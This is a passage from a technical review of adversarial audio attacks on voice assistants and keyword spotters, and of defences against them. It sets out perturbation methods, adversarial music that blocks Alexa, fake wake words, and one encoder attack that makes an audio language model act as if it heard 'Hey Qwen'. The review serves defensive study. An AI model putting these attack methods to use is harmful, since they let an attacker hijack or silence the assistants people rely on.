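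Li and colleagues attacked the same network design as Gong and colleagues, using the same ten commands. In digital tests that varied the delay in one-millisecond steps, the pulses produced the chosen word 96.8 percent of the time. When loudspeakers played both the recorded commands and the pulses in an office and an apartment, the figure was 89.9 percent. With four people speaking live, the attack worked in 237 of 240 attempts. The pulse could be quieter than the voice. When one participant spoke at about 60 decibels of sound pressure, a pulse at 50 decibels succeeded in 47 of 50 attempts, and one at 45 decibels, close to the background noise, succeeded in 32.

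Each of these pulses is universal only within a single command. Li and colleagues computed a separate pulse for each pair of spoken word and chosen word, 90 in all, and trained each on recordings of one command. A pulse that turns "yes" into "no" works for new speakers and at any position within the clip, but the attacker has to expect the speaker to say "yes". A sound that turned every command into "no" would be harder to find.

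This also means that comparing Li and colleagues' 96.8 percent with Gong and colleagues' 43.5 percent doesn't fairly show that listening is useless. Li and colleagues had the network's gradients, could shape all 8,000 samples of the pulse, and knew the spoken word. Gong and colleagues could only query the network and choose five moments, though they had an easier goal because they accepted any wrong answer. Li and colleagues object that the earlier attack still needs some synchronization with the speech and was never tried through the air, and their own evidence is much stronger on both points.

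*AudioFool* (2023) removes the dependence on timing more directly. It uses signals whose energy at each frequency stays constant over time, so the mix of frequencies is the same whenever the sound starts.

### Predicting the perturbation ahead

*Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage* (Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick, 2021) aims to protect conversations from eavesdropping software that transcribes speech. Its network takes the last two seconds of speech and produces half a second of sound, to play half a second later. It is trained to produce the single sound that most disrupts transcription, on average, across the speech likely to follow, and it doesn't try to predict the words.

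The usual measure for full speech recognition is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. It can exceed 100 percent because added words count as errors. On recorded sentences, the predicted sound raised the error rate of the recognizer DeepSpeech from 11.3 to 80.2 percent, while white noise of the same amplitude raised it only to 12.8 percent. A PGD perturbation computed from past speech and played over later speech raised it to 20.5 percent, and one computed from the whole recording raised it to 100.9 percent.

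About two-thirds of the errors the attack added depended on matching the sound to the speech. When Chiquier and colleagues swapped the sounds between recordings, the error rate fell from 80.2 to 35.0 percent.

The attack was not tested on isolated commands, and this design could not disrupt them. It needs two seconds of speech and another half second before it plays anything, and a one-word command is over by then. A shorter listening period might not help much, since short words were also harder to disrupt within sentences. For example, "remembered" became almost unrecognizable to the software, while "held" and "often" were unaffected.

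Later work combines prepared sounds with predicted ones. *VSMask* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), which protects live speech from voice cloning, faced the same gap at the start of each sentence. It covers the gap with a universal perturbation and switches to predicted perturbations once enough speech has arrived. The universal perturbation would cover the whole of a one-word command. *ROOM* (Guesmi, Khasawneh and colleagues, 2022) saves computing time by starting the attack from a pattern computed in advance and refining it for each input. This made PGD up to 12 times faster, but it was tested only on images.

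### Streaming attacks in 2025 and 2026

Recent attacks mostly target systems that transcribe whole sentences. *Hearing the Unspoken* adds a forecast of the coming words. The attacker transcribes the first one to four seconds of speech, a language model continues the text, and a network uses the sound and the text to produce a three-second perturbation. At an SNR of 20 dB, the attack's best case raised the word error rate of the recognizer Wav2Vec 2.0 from 2 to 35.6 percent. A reimplementation of the generator from Chiquier and colleagues raised it to 12.2 percent in the same setting.

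The best case assumes the perturbation is ready as soon as listening ends, but computing it takes 0.6 seconds on average. The table gives word error rates in percent at three delays, averaged over the four listening times.

| Delay | Universal sound | Network using sound only | Network using sound and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 13.8 | 15.6 | 27.9 |
| 0.5 s | 13.9 | 17.1 | 19.2 |
| 1.0 s | 12.2 | 14.2 | 17.0 |

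At the delays a live attacker would face, listening and forecasting together improve on a prepared sound by about five percentage points. It is unclear whether the accuracy of the forecast helps. With no delay, replacing the forecast with a transcript of the words actually spoken weakened the attack, lowering the average error rate from 27.9 to 17.9 percent.

The offline comparison in *Hearing the Unspoken* is also weak. PGD averaged only 14.2 percent with the whole recording, although an attacker with that recording could have reused the live attack's perturbation and done at least as well. The PGD search must have stopped far short of the best perturbation, so the live attack's better result is little evidence of how close it comes to the worst case. The perturbations had almost no effect on Whisper, a recognizer of a different design, and the tests did not include playback through the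 air.

Prepared sounds have improved more clearly. In *GhostPrefix*, Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026) play a sound of about one second just before the speech or in a pause, instead of over it. The sound can insert a sentence at the start of the transcript or replace the whole transcript. Insertion worked in 97.6 percent of digital tests across 13 recognizers, and replacement, reported for eight of them, worked in 93.4 percent. When the sound was played through the air, on a smaller set of models, the rates were 91.5 percent for insertion and 89.5 percent for replacement. The attack also worked on live conversation.

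The conditions still favoured the attacker, who knew the recognizer's weights and, in the indoor tests, had a loudspeaker 10 to 20 centimetres from the victim's laptop. Li and colleagues had placed theirs more than two and a half metres away. Listeners gave the attack sounds average naturalness ratings between 2.4 and 2.9 out of 5, compared with 4.1 for real notifications and car horns.

At least one recent universal attack still succeeds less often on short commands than on longer speech. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) describes a single perturbation that makes a language model with audio input respond as if it had received the wake phrase "Hey Qwen". The attack succeeded on 78 and 79 percent of recordings in two collections of longer speech, but on 61 percent of the one-second Speech Commands clips.

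The replacement attack in *GhostPrefix* would not work directly on a keyword spotter. It relies on the recognizer generating a transcript one piece at a time, with each piece depending on the ones before. A sound at the beginning can then control the first words and make the recognizer stop before it transcribes the real speech. A spotter that classifies only the last second of audio produces no transcript, and a sound can't affect its predictions after leaving that window.

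## Wake words triggered or blocked by sound in a room

A sound played in a room can make a voice assistant ignore its wake word or wake without it. On an Amazon Echo, a small model on the device listens constantly for "Alexa". When it detects the word, the Echo streams the audio to Amazon's servers, where a larger model checks for the word again before the assistant answers. As with the iPhone's two stages, an attacker has to fool both models to wake the assistant but only one to block it.

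Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, gained full access to a first-generation Echo and read its detector's scores, which run from 0 to 1. The Echo starts streaming audio when the score exceeds 0.57. This threshold drops to 0.43 while the Echo is playing music or in a call, presumably because its own sound makes the wake word harder to hear. A score between 0.1 and the threshold counts as a near miss, and the Echo uploads no audio.

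### An imitation of Alexa's detector

In *Adversarial Music* (2019), Li, Qu and colleagues tried to block the wake word with background music. They targeted Amazon's small wake-word detector partly because Amazon updates it much less often than its cloud models, so an attack on it should work for longer.

Li and colleagues couldn't compute gradients for the real detector because they didn't have its weights. They instead built and trained an imitation from the design that Amazon's researchers had published. Four layers extract features from each frame of sound, and a narrow layer compresses them. The model then joins the results from neighbouring frames, and six more layers detect whether the wake word is present. It first learned general speech sounds from large collections of recordings, then the six sounds of "Alexa" from ten people who each said the word ten times. Li and colleagues expanded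 these 100 recordings to 2,000 by changing their speed, tempo and volume.

### Guitar notes as the perturbation

The attack doesn't adjust individual audio samples. It composes guitar-like music and adjusts only the pitch and volume of each note. The notes come from the Karplus–Strong algorithm, which imitates a plucked string. For a 200 Hz note at 16,000 samples a second, the program starts with 80 random numbers, enough for one cycle. It then computes each new sample from two neighbouring samples about one cycle earlier:

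y[n] = γ · (y[n − D] + y[n − D + 1]) / 2

Here D is the cycle length (80 samples) and γ sets how quickly the note dies away. Repeating the pattern every 80 samples produces the pitch. The averaging smooths the pattern a little more on each pass, so the high frequencies fade first, as they do on a real string.

The program interpolates between samples so that the pitch can vary smoothly. The attacker can therefore compute how the detector's loss changes with each note's pitch and volume, and use PGD to raise it. The projection step keeps every pitch within the range of a piano and every volume between 0 and 100 decibels. The attack maximizes the average of

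L(f(t(x + δ)), y) − α · M(x, δ)

over many recordings x and simulated rooms t, where δ is the music, f is the imitation detector, y is the correct answer and L is the loss. M measures how far the music exceeds the level that the speech would mask for a human listener, and α sets the weight of that penalty. People can still hear the music, but they have little reason to think it is an attack.

### What rooms and loudspeakers change

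A microphone receives each sound directly and again as echoes from the walls and furniture. If an echo travels one metre further than the direct sound, it arrives 2.9 milliseconds later, or 47 samples at 16 kHz. That delay is one cycle of a 343 Hz tone, which the echo strengthens, and half a cycle of a 172 Hz tone, which the echo partly cancels. Moving the loudspeaker changes which frequencies the echoes strengthen or weaken, so music tuned for one position may fail in another.

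Li and colleagues simulated these echoes from the size of the room and the positions in it, and optimized the music over many arrangements. Without the simulation, the music lost its effect on Alexa, though they give no figures. They simulated the same arrangements they later tested, so the results may not carry over to an unfamiliar room. The loss function also applies one set of echoes to the voice and the music together, although the two came from different places in the tests.

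The choice of loudspeaker also affects the attack. Li and colleagues tried three and reported results for the one that worked best, which was built into a laptop. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025), which concerns speaker verification, describes a way to account for the effects of both the equipment and the room. A neural network learns how the whole path from loudspeaker to microphone alters a sound, using recordings from before and after playback, and the attacker optimizes the perturbation through that network.

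Perturbations that still work when played through a speaker are usually easy to hear. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) describes this as a continuing limitation of attacks on speech recognition, so attackers still benefit from disguising the sound as music.

### Results on the imitation and on Alexa

The table shows recall and the F1 score. Recall is the share of wake words detected. The F1 score combines recall with precision, which is the share of detections that were correct. A perfect detector scores 1 on all three.

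| Detector | How it received the sound | Recall, without → with music | F1, without → with music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Digitally | 0.94 → 0.11 | 0.955 → 0.117 |
| Imitation | Through the air | 0.91 → 0.09 | 0.934 → 0.110 |
| Real Alexa | Through the air | 0.92 → 0.10 | 0.925 → 0.110 |

The digital result applies only to the imitation, because Li and colleagues could not feed audio files directly into the Echo's detector. In over-the-air tests, the attack transferred to the Echo with almost no loss of effectiveness, which is unusual for an attack built on an imitation.

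The precision figures behind these F1 scores are hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' statement that false alarms were relatively uncommon. Alexa's precision fell from 0.93 to 0.11, which implies about eight false alarms for every correct detection. Recall is the better measure of a blocking attack.

In a larger test on the real Echo, a man and a woman each said "Alexa" at about 70 decibels, five times in every combination of distance, angle and music volume. Alexa responded to 20 of 270 attempts with the music at 70 decibels, 27 at 60, 62 at 50, and 107 at 40. Even at 40 decibels, where the music had only about a thirtieth of the amplitude of the speech, Alexa failed to respond to most attempts. Below 40 decibels, the attack stopped working. It also weakened with distance. Over all volumes, Alexa responded 13 percent of the time with the loudspeaker 1.4 metres from the Echo and 26 percent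 of the time at 2.3 metres.

Ordinary music barely affected Alexa's response to its wake word. At 70 decibels and 2.3 metres, Alexa responded to 14 of 90 attempts while the adversarial music played and 89 of 90 while real guitar music played. It also responded to at least 86 of 90 attempts during random tunes and random notes from the same synthesizer, so the optimization caused the effect, not the guitar sound alone.

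The music must overlap the wake word, and it had no effect when it started a second after the word. When the music played on a loop, Alexa responded to only 4 of 90 attempts, so an attacker can leave it playing and avoid the timing problem that complicates attacks on spoken commands. The evidence on the Echo comes from one home, two speakers and the device's 2019 software.

### Sounds that wake a speaker by mistake

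Schönherr and colleagues played 13 days of television, news and recorded speech to 11 smart speakers placed about a metre from the loudspeaker. The wake word "Alexa" had about 100 false triggers, or one every three hours. Apple's "Hey Siri" had fewer than ten, and Microsoft's "Cortana" had nearly 200. Many false triggers came from similar-sounding phrases, such as "a lesson" for "Alexa" and "a city" for "Hey Siri". Six hours of noise without speech caused no false triggers.

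The cloud check also accepted about half of the false triggers for some wake words. Microsoft's cloud check accepted only 8 of 197.

Ahmed, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Towards More Robust Keyword Spotting for Voice Assistants*, tested five Echos placed around a lab, first disconnected from the internet to measure the small detector alone, then reconnected to include the cloud check. They used phrases that had triggered Echos before or that sounded like a wake word, so the counts are far higher than a household would see.

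| Wake word | Phrases played | False activations per Echo, offline | False activations per Echo, online | Online, if three of five Echos had to agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa | 985 | 34 | 17 | 9 |
| Amazon | 808 | 39 | 41 | 22 |
| Computer | 1,738 | 164 | 123 | 75 |
| Echo | 596 | 47 | 37 | 24 |

The cloud check halved the false activations for "Alexa" but made no difference for "Amazon". Some of the variation is due to chance, because an Echo doesn't always respond the same way to the same recording.

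Ahmed and colleagues timed the false activations by how long the Echo's light stayed on. The median was 6.3 seconds and the longest was 86 seconds, and they conclude that up to a minute of private speech can reach the cloud. However, Schönherr and colleagues found that the light also stays on while Alexa speaks its answer, after the server has signaled the Echo to stop sending audio, so these durations are upper limits on how much speech each Echo uploaded.

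### EKOS, a vote among devices

Ahmed and colleagues propose a defence called EKOS, in which several devices in a home vote on whether someone said the keyword. Laptops, phones and tablets keep the most recent sound from their microphones, and the process runs as follows:

1. The main assistant detects a keyword and asks the other devices to check.
2. Each device filters its own recording, keeping one of three low frequency bands and one of three high ones. It might keep 700 to 1,700 Hz and 4,300 to 6,050 Hz, for example. There are nine possible pairs, and the device picks one at random.
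3. The device passes the filtered sound to a network trained for that pair of bands. It chooses the network's design at random too.
4. Each network returns the keyword it detected, without a score, and the assistant accepts the answer with the most votes.

The networks all have the same task but differ in their design, the frequencies they receive and the placement of their microphones. Filtering works because speech carries much of the same information at several frequencies, so a network can often recognize a word from part of the spectrum. A perturbation at 500 Hz can't affect a network that never receives that frequency. If five networks vote, an attacker has to fool at least three of them with one sound to control the result.

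Users who only want fewer accidental activations can turn the filtering off and give every network the full spectrum. Ahmed and colleagues tested this version on Speech Commands with simulated rooms. The most accurate single network was wrong 7.0 percent of the time, and five networks of randomly chosen designs were together wrong 4.9 percent of the time. If five networks each erred independently 7 percent of the time, three or more would be wrong about 0.3 percent of the time. The networks must therefore make most of their errors on the same recordings, probably because unclear recordings are hard for all of them to classify.

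Filtering makes individual networks less accurate, but having five filtered networks vote raises accuracy by about six percentage points, roughly back to that of a single unfiltered network. These accuracies were measured on clips, so they are weak evidence about false alarms on a continuous stream. The Echo counts are more direct evidence, but they cover only the vote, because Ahmed and colleagues couldn't add filters to a commercial product. For "Alexa", the vote detected 63 of 69 real wake words, compared with an average of 59 for a single Echo, and had about half as many false activations. For "Computer", one of the five Echos alone did better than the vote.

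### Attacks on the vote

Ahmed and colleagues ran adaptive white-box attacks, which optimize one perturbation against all the networks and filters in the ensemble. In simulation, the attacker needed a larger budget against five networks than against one ordinary network to cause the same rate of false activations. The perturbation was also harder to hide behind loud parts of the speech, because some networks don't receive the frequencies of those parts.

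They then played 90 examples each of two attacks through a loudspeaker in the lab. They also tried sounds from *Devil's Whisper*, an earlier attack on commercial assistants, on the real Echos. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Attack, played through the air | Average single device | Vote of five |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on the full ensemble | 66 | 53 |
| PGD on the full ensemble, optimized over simulated rooms | 60 | 46 |
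| *Devil's Whisper*, Echos 0.7 to 3 m away | 16 | 0 |
| *Devil's Whisper*, all Echos 1 m away | 47 | 45 |

For the PGD attacks, each "single device" runs one of the filtered networks from the ensemble. Ahmed and colleagues didn't play an attack designed for one ordinary, unfiltered network, so these results don't show how much safer EKOS is than no defence. The PGD attacks always succeeded in simulation, but more than a quarter of them failed on every device when played through the air.

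Simulating rooms made Ahmed and colleagues' attack less successful, whereas Li and colleagues had found simulation essential. One likely reason is that Li and colleagues simulated the positions they later tested, while Ahmed and colleagues optimized over 20 randomly generated rooms. Ahmed and colleagues also point to microphone distortion and noise, which their simulation left out.

The *Devil's Whisper* attack was not adaptive, because its sounds were not designed to defeat the vote. The vote stopped the attack completely when only one Echo was near the loudspeaker, but it was barely better than the average Echo when all five were a metre away. Most of the protection therefore came from distance, and an attacker with a louder or better-placed loudspeaker could remove much of it.

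Ahmed and colleagues also randomly selected new filters and networks after creating the PGD sounds, and accuracy improved. But those sounds targeted one known selection. An attacker who knew the selection was random would probably optimize sounds over many possible selections, and the researchers did not play sounds made that way.

Ahmed and colleagues say that EKOS is provably harder to attack. They argue that fooling three particular networks takes a perturbation at least as large as fooling one of them, since the attacker has to satisfy the same condition and two more. This argument gives no minimum for how much larger the perturbation must be, so EKOS provides no robustness certificate.

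### Why a cloud check doesn't protect privacy

If the cloud rejects a false activation, the assistant ignores whatever followed, so no one can use it to buy something or unlock a door. But the cloud has to receive the audio before it can check it. Schönherr and colleagues found that a rejected trigger still uploads at least one to two seconds of audio, including about half a second from before the supposed wake word. If the cloud also accepts the trigger, the Echo can easily upload ten seconds or more.

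Amazon also keeps recordings of false activations, as it does other recordings. Its help pages have disclosed this since at least 2019, as well as human review of a very small sample of requests, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) in a privacy case against the company. Customers can delete recordings, but only after they have been uploaded. Three Echo models offered on-device processing until Amazon ended the option on 28 March 2025, according to The Washington Times (2025). Amazon moved the affected customers to a setting that deletes recordings after the cloud has processed them.

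EKOS could prevent some uploads because its vote takes place before the assistant contacts the cloud. The vote took 0.32 seconds on average. But EKOS requires several more devices in the home to keep their microphones on, unlike defences that fit inside one small device.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The same order from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington cites plaintiffs' evidence of one to three false activations per Alexa device per month, and hundreds of millions in total. It also gives a rate of about one error per million decisions, or 2.4 errors a month for a device making some 2.4 million decisions. At the rate Schönherr and colleagues measured, a device would have about 240 false activations a month if a television played constantly. But most homes are quiet for much of the day, and the detector may have improved since 2020. The court observes that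 the rate also depends heavily on the household, for example on whether someone there is named Alexa or drives a Lexus.

Google agreed to pay $68 million to settle claims that its assistant recorded people after wrongly detecting "Hey Google" in speech, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026). Google denied wrongdoing.

Some unintended activations are hard to catch even after the cloud has transcribed the speech. *Not All Speech Is Intent* (Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav, 2026) studied 3,667 interactions with a commercial assistant, of which 1,309 were unintended, though it doesn't present this share as the normal rate. A 14-billion-parameter language model judged whether each request was intentional, using the transcript, features of the sound and the device's state. At one setting, it let through 75 percent of the unintended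 activations and wrongly rejected 11 percent of intended requests that had noise or other problems. Adding a memory of past mistakes reduced these figures to 59 and 7 percent, though some of the same interactions were also used to build the memory.

An unexplained recording may have a cause other than the wake-word detector. TechSpot's *Meta's smart glasses were recording conversations without the wake phrase, company admits* (2026) describes users who found saved conversations after a software update, although no one had said "Hey Meta". Meta said it had resolved the problem but did not explain the cause.

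In *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023), the most effective deliberately crafted fake wake words activated Alexa, Google's assistant and Siri every time, and Samsung's Bixby 70 percent of the time. They sounded so similar to the real wake words that a person might also have misheard them.

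## Defending keyword spotters small enough for a device

Many keyword spotters have to run alone, without a vote like the one in EKOS. Training can make such a spotter's network harder to fool without adding computation on the device. A filter can instead remove the perturbation before the sound reaches the network, but it uses time and memory for every window.

### Adversarial training favours large networks

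Adversarial training means training a network on adversarial examples made against it. For each batch of recordings, projected gradient descent (PGD) finds perturbations that raise the network's loss, and training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed recordings. With a ten-step attack, each update takes about eleven gradient computations instead of one, but the finished network is no larger or slower than the same network trained normally.

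Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's error under attack into two parts. The natural error is the share of clean inputs it gets wrong. The boundary error is the share it gets right but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. Their training method, TRADES, has a term for each part. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, writes the loss in a form equivalent to

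L_TRADES = CE(f(x), y) + β · max KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ))

CE is the usual training loss on the clean recording x with label y. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the perturbation δ changes the network's scores, and the maximum is over all perturbations within the budget. Suppose an attack changes the scores for two words from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, which leaves the prediction the same but gives a divergence of 0.23. With β = 6, the value *SORA* uses for images, the penalty is 1.36, compared with a clean loss of 0.11. Training therefore moves the boundary away from this recording, even if some unusual clean recordings end up on the wrong side.

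In *VIC-KD*, Guimarães, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) measured how TRADES affects large and small networks on the 12-class Speech Commands task. They attacked each network with AutoAttack, which combines several gradient-based attacks, and allowed every sample to change by up to 0.0015. For a clip with an RMS level of 0.1, that is an SNR of at least 36 dB. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Network | Parameters | Clean, normal → TRADES | Under attack, normal → TRADES |
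|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec 2.0 | 94.4 million | 99.1 → 97.6 | 9.4 → 93.8 |
| WavLM | 94.4 million | 98.9 → 98.0 | 6.5 → 94.8 |
| XVector | 80,400 | 96.4 → 94.7 | 3.1 → 80.3 |
| TC-ResNet | 67,700 | 95.0 → 93.7 | 2.7 → 79.3 |

TRADES lowered clean accuracy by one to two percentage points, regardless of network size. The small networks were much less accurate under attack, mainly because of boundary error. After TRADES, XVector's error under attack was 19.7 percent, with 5.3 points from natural error and 14.4 from boundary error. Wav2Vec 2.0 had 2.4 points of natural error and 3.8 of boundary error. Keeping the boundaries away from every recording probably takes a more complicated function than separating the words does, and a small network has less capacity to learn one.

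### Distilling a large speech model into a small one

Knowledge distillation trains a small network, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher. Ordinary distillation matches the teacher's scores on clean recordings. Two earlier methods, ARD and RSLAD, add adversarial examples but still match scores. VIC-KD instead matches the teacher's internal representation, the list of numbers the teacher uses to compute its output.

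The teacher is either Wav2Vec 2.0 or WavLM. Both learned general features of speech from unlabelled recordings before Guimarães and colleagues fine-tuned them on the commands. The student is XVector or TC-ResNet, and each training step works as follows:

1. The program makes two versions of a recording, for example one with added noise and one with an echo or a changed speed.
2. The teacher receives one version and produces a representation z.
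3. A ten-step attack perturbs the other version within the budget of 0.0015, and the student receives the result.
4. The student classifies the command. A separate layer also converts its internal representation into a vector z′ of the same length as z.
5. The program adjusts the student's weights to improve the classification and bring z′ closer to z.

The device needs only the student and its classifier, so VIC-KD adds no computation there. At one byte per weight, XVector would take about 80 kilobytes, within the usual range for microcontrollers. However, Guimarães and colleagues didn't test a compressed version or run the network on a device.

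### What each term of the loss prevents

The complete loss is a weighted average of two losses, with a weight w between 0 and 1:

L = w · L_TRADES + (1 − w) · L_VIC

L_VIC = Inv(Z, Z′) + Var(Z′) + Cov(Z′)

Z and Z′ contain the teacher's and student's vectors for a batch of n recordings. The three terms come from Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, a method for learning image features without labels. For vectors of length d, they are:

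- **Invariance:** Inv = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − z′ᵢ‖²
- **Variance:** Var = (1/d) Σⱼ max(0, 1 − sⱼ), where sⱼ is the standard deviation of the student's jth number across the batch
- **Covariance:** Cov = (1/d) Σⱼ≠ₖ Cⱼₖ², where Cⱼₖ is the covariance of the student's jth and kth numbers

The invariance term adds a penalty when a perturbation, noise or echo moves the student's vector away from the teacher's. The variance term prevents collapse, in which the student gives nearly the same vector for every recording. It penalizes any component of the vector whose standard deviation across recordings falls below 1. Bardes and colleagues use the standard deviation instead of the variance because the variance's gradient fades to zero as the vectors converge, which is when a gradient is most needed to separate them.

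The covariance term prevents the student from storing the same information twice, which matters because a network with 80,000 weights has little room for repetition. Suppose the vectors for four recordings are (1, 1), (1, 1), (−1, −1) and (−1, −1). Both numbers vary enough to make the variance term zero, but the second always repeats the first, so the covariance term is 1.78. If the vectors are instead (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), the covariance term is zero and the student can distinguish all four recordings.

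In the original method, both networks learn together and could make the invariance term zero by always producing the same vector. VIC-KD's teacher already distinguishes the commands, so a student with a constant output would not match it. But a small student that can't match the teacher closely could still reduce its squared error by keeping its outputs near the average of the teacher's vectors, which would bring different commands closer together. The variance term probably helps prevent this. Guimarães and colleagues don't report removing the terms one at a time, so each term's contribution is unclear.

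### Accuracy of the small networks

The table compares VIC-KD with earlier methods on the 12-class task, at the same AutoAttack budget of 0.0015. In the distillation rows, the teacher is a WavLM network without adversarial training.

| Training method | XVector, clean | XVector, under attack | TC-ResNet, clean | TC-ResNet, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES without a teacher | 94.7 | 80.3 | 93.7 | 79.3 |
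| Ordinary distillation | 96.9 | 8.0 | 96.2 | 9.3 |
| ARD | 95.3 | 78.3 | 95.2 | 74.1 |
| RSLAD | 95.3 | 81.3 | 95.1 | 77.2 |
| VIC-KD | 95.9 | 86.1 | 95.4 | 83.3 |

VIC-KD was the most accurate under attack for both students, and it had higher clean accuracy than TRADES, ARD or RSLAD. XVector lost only half a point of clean accuracy compared with normal training, but it was still nearly nine points less accurate under attack than the large WavLM network with TRADES. Guimarães and colleagues report relative gains of 12 percent over ARD and 8 percent over RSLAD. These match the TC-ResNet results, where the differences are about nine and six percentage points.

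Part of VIC-KD's advantage comes from using varied versions of each recording, which ARD and RSLAD apparently lacked in this comparison. When Guimarães and colleagues gave ARD and RSLAD the same kind of varied recordings for TC-ResNet, both improved and overtook TRADES without a teacher. VIC-KD was still the best, but by a smaller margin than in the table. It also takes four times as long to train as RSLAD.

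Making the teacher robust first helped little. A student distilled in the ordinary way from a robust teacher was still right less than 8 percent of the time under attack, below the 8.3 percent expected from guessing among 12 classes. With VIC-KD, robust and ordinary teachers gave similar results.

AutoAttack was an adaptive test of VIC-KD because it optimized its perturbations against the student's weights, which contain the whole defence. Standard AutoAttack also includes a gradient-free search to catch networks whose gradients are misleading, but Guimarães and colleagues don't list that search among the attacks they ran.

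The result holds for isolated clips and one kind of budget. Networks can also seem more robust when an attack stops early. In *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) separately tested an adversarially trained network on spoken digits. When the attack could change each audio sample by up to 0.002, the network was right 86 percent of the time after ten steps of PGD and 71 percent after a hundred. An attack limited instead to an l2 norm of 0.253 reduced accuracy to 65 percent. That is the largest l2 norm the first budget allows over 16,000 samples (0.002 × √16,000), so the second attacker could use every perturbation available to the first and many others.

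### SpotOn's filter and query detector

Jabbeen, Kumar and Sen (2024), in *SpotOn*, defend a keyword spotter while it is running. Their system tries to recover the spoken keyword from a perturbed recording and to detect when someone is using the device to develop an attack. For each second of sound, it works as follows:

1. The device computes an acoustic fingerprint, a set of short codes for distinctive features of the sound, and compares it with those of earlier recordings.
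2. At the same time, a mel filter reduces the recording to the energy in each frequency band and discards the phase, the exact timing of the waves. It then estimates a waveform that would have roughly those energies.
3. The spotter computes its features from the rebuilt sound, and a transformer classifies them. Transformers compare all parts of a recording with one another when they process it.
4. If enough of the fingerprint matches earlier ones, the device withholds the answer. Otherwise it acts on the keyword.

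The fingerprint check works because a black-box attacker usually sends many slightly different versions of the same recording. Jabbeen and colleagues tested it against the genetic algorithm that Alzantot and colleagues had used on Speech Commands clips. That attack needed an average of 240 queries, and the check caught 99 percent of attempts after an average of five queries.

They don't report testing an attacker who disguises the queries, for example by mixing in different background sounds. An attacker can also avoid the detector by developing the perturbation on another network. This worked poorly with the genetic algorithm, whose examples made against seven other networks left the transformer 87 to 94 percent accurate. A white-box attacker doesn't need to query the device, and Jabbeen and colleagues suggest hiding the model in protected hardware.

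The next table gives the percent accuracy of the full transformer and of a compressed version. Gong and colleagues developed the live attack. The white-box attack is adapted from one that Carlini and Wagner developed against speech transcription.

| Attack | Full model, no filter | Full model, mel filter | Compressed model, no filter | Compressed model, mel filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 58 | 82 | 51 | 74 |
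| Live attack | 99 | 79 | 95 | 73 |
| White-box attack | 10 | 91 | 8 | 87 |

The filter helped greatly against the white-box attack but lowered accuracy under the live attack by about 20 points. In another table, Jabbeen and colleagues report 90 percent accuracy, not 99, for the full model under the live attack without a filter. Clean accuracy is also uncertain. They report 98 percent in their introduction but 94.7 percent in a table for the transformer without the filter, and they say it stays above 95 percent with the filter.

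Jabbeen and colleagues chose a transformer because seven other networks were right only 1 to 17 percent of the time under the genetic algorithm attack. But without the filter, the transformer was only 10 percent accurate under the white-box attack. Wav2Vec 2.0 and WavLM are also built on transformers, and AutoAttack defeated both when they were trained normally. The design seems to make a black-box search harder but to give little protection against an attacker who has the gradients.

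### The missing attack on SpotOn

Jabbeen and colleagues show that the mel filter disrupts perturbations made for an unfiltered network, but they report no attack optimized through the filter. An attacker who knows about the filter could include it in the search and keep only changes that still work after filtering.

They rely on earlier evidence from *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021), which used the same kind of filter to protect the speech recognizer DeepSpeech. That defence transcribes a recording before and after filtering and raises an alarm if the transcripts differ too much. Against attackers unaware of the defence, all five filters tested were at least 83 percent accurate at telling attacks from normal speech. Attackers who adapted to the defence reduced three of the five to 50 percent, no better than chance, with changes of no more than 0.015 per sample.

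The mel filter withstood larger changes. Its detection accuracy was 95.5 percent with the same budget of 0.015, and fell to chance only when the largest change averaged 0.075. A change of that size is clearly audible and about 30 times what the attacker needed without a defence.

This doesn't establish that SpotOn is equally hard to attack. The attacker on DeepSpeech had to produce a complete chosen sentence both before and after filtering, so that the transcripts would match. SpotOn classifies only the filtered sound, so its attacker needs just one wrong word from one version. Hussain and colleagues explain that classification is easier to attack than transcription because the attacker has to control only a single label.

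Wu and colleagues attacked several simple filters on spoken digit recognition, a task much closer to keyword spotting. They smoothed, downsampled or band-limited the recordings and let the attacker optimize through each filter. An attack with a budget of 0.002 and a hundred steps reduced accuracy to 1 percent with every filter, the same as with no filter. They didn't test SpotOn's mel filter.

Their own defence, AudioPure, adds a little random noise to the recording and then uses a diffusion model, a network that turns noisy sound into clean speech in small steps, to remove the noise and perturbation together. Under the same attack, which included the full purification process, its accuracy was 84 percent, compared with 71 percent for adversarial training, though its accuracy on clean recordings was 97 percent instead of 100. AudioPure takes about one second per clip on a desktop graphics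 processor, ten times as long as classification alone, so it isn't practical for a small device.

Jabbeen and colleagues also tried a defence that needs no filter. Each device shuffles its features into a secret order, and its network learns from them in that order. With 40 features per frame, there are 40! possible orders, far too many to guess. Examples from the genetic algorithm mostly failed on devices with a different order, where accuracy was 85 to 94 percent. White-box examples still transferred, and accuracy on the other devices was only 15 to 31 percent, so the attacker didn't need to discover a device's order.

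### Time and memory on real devices

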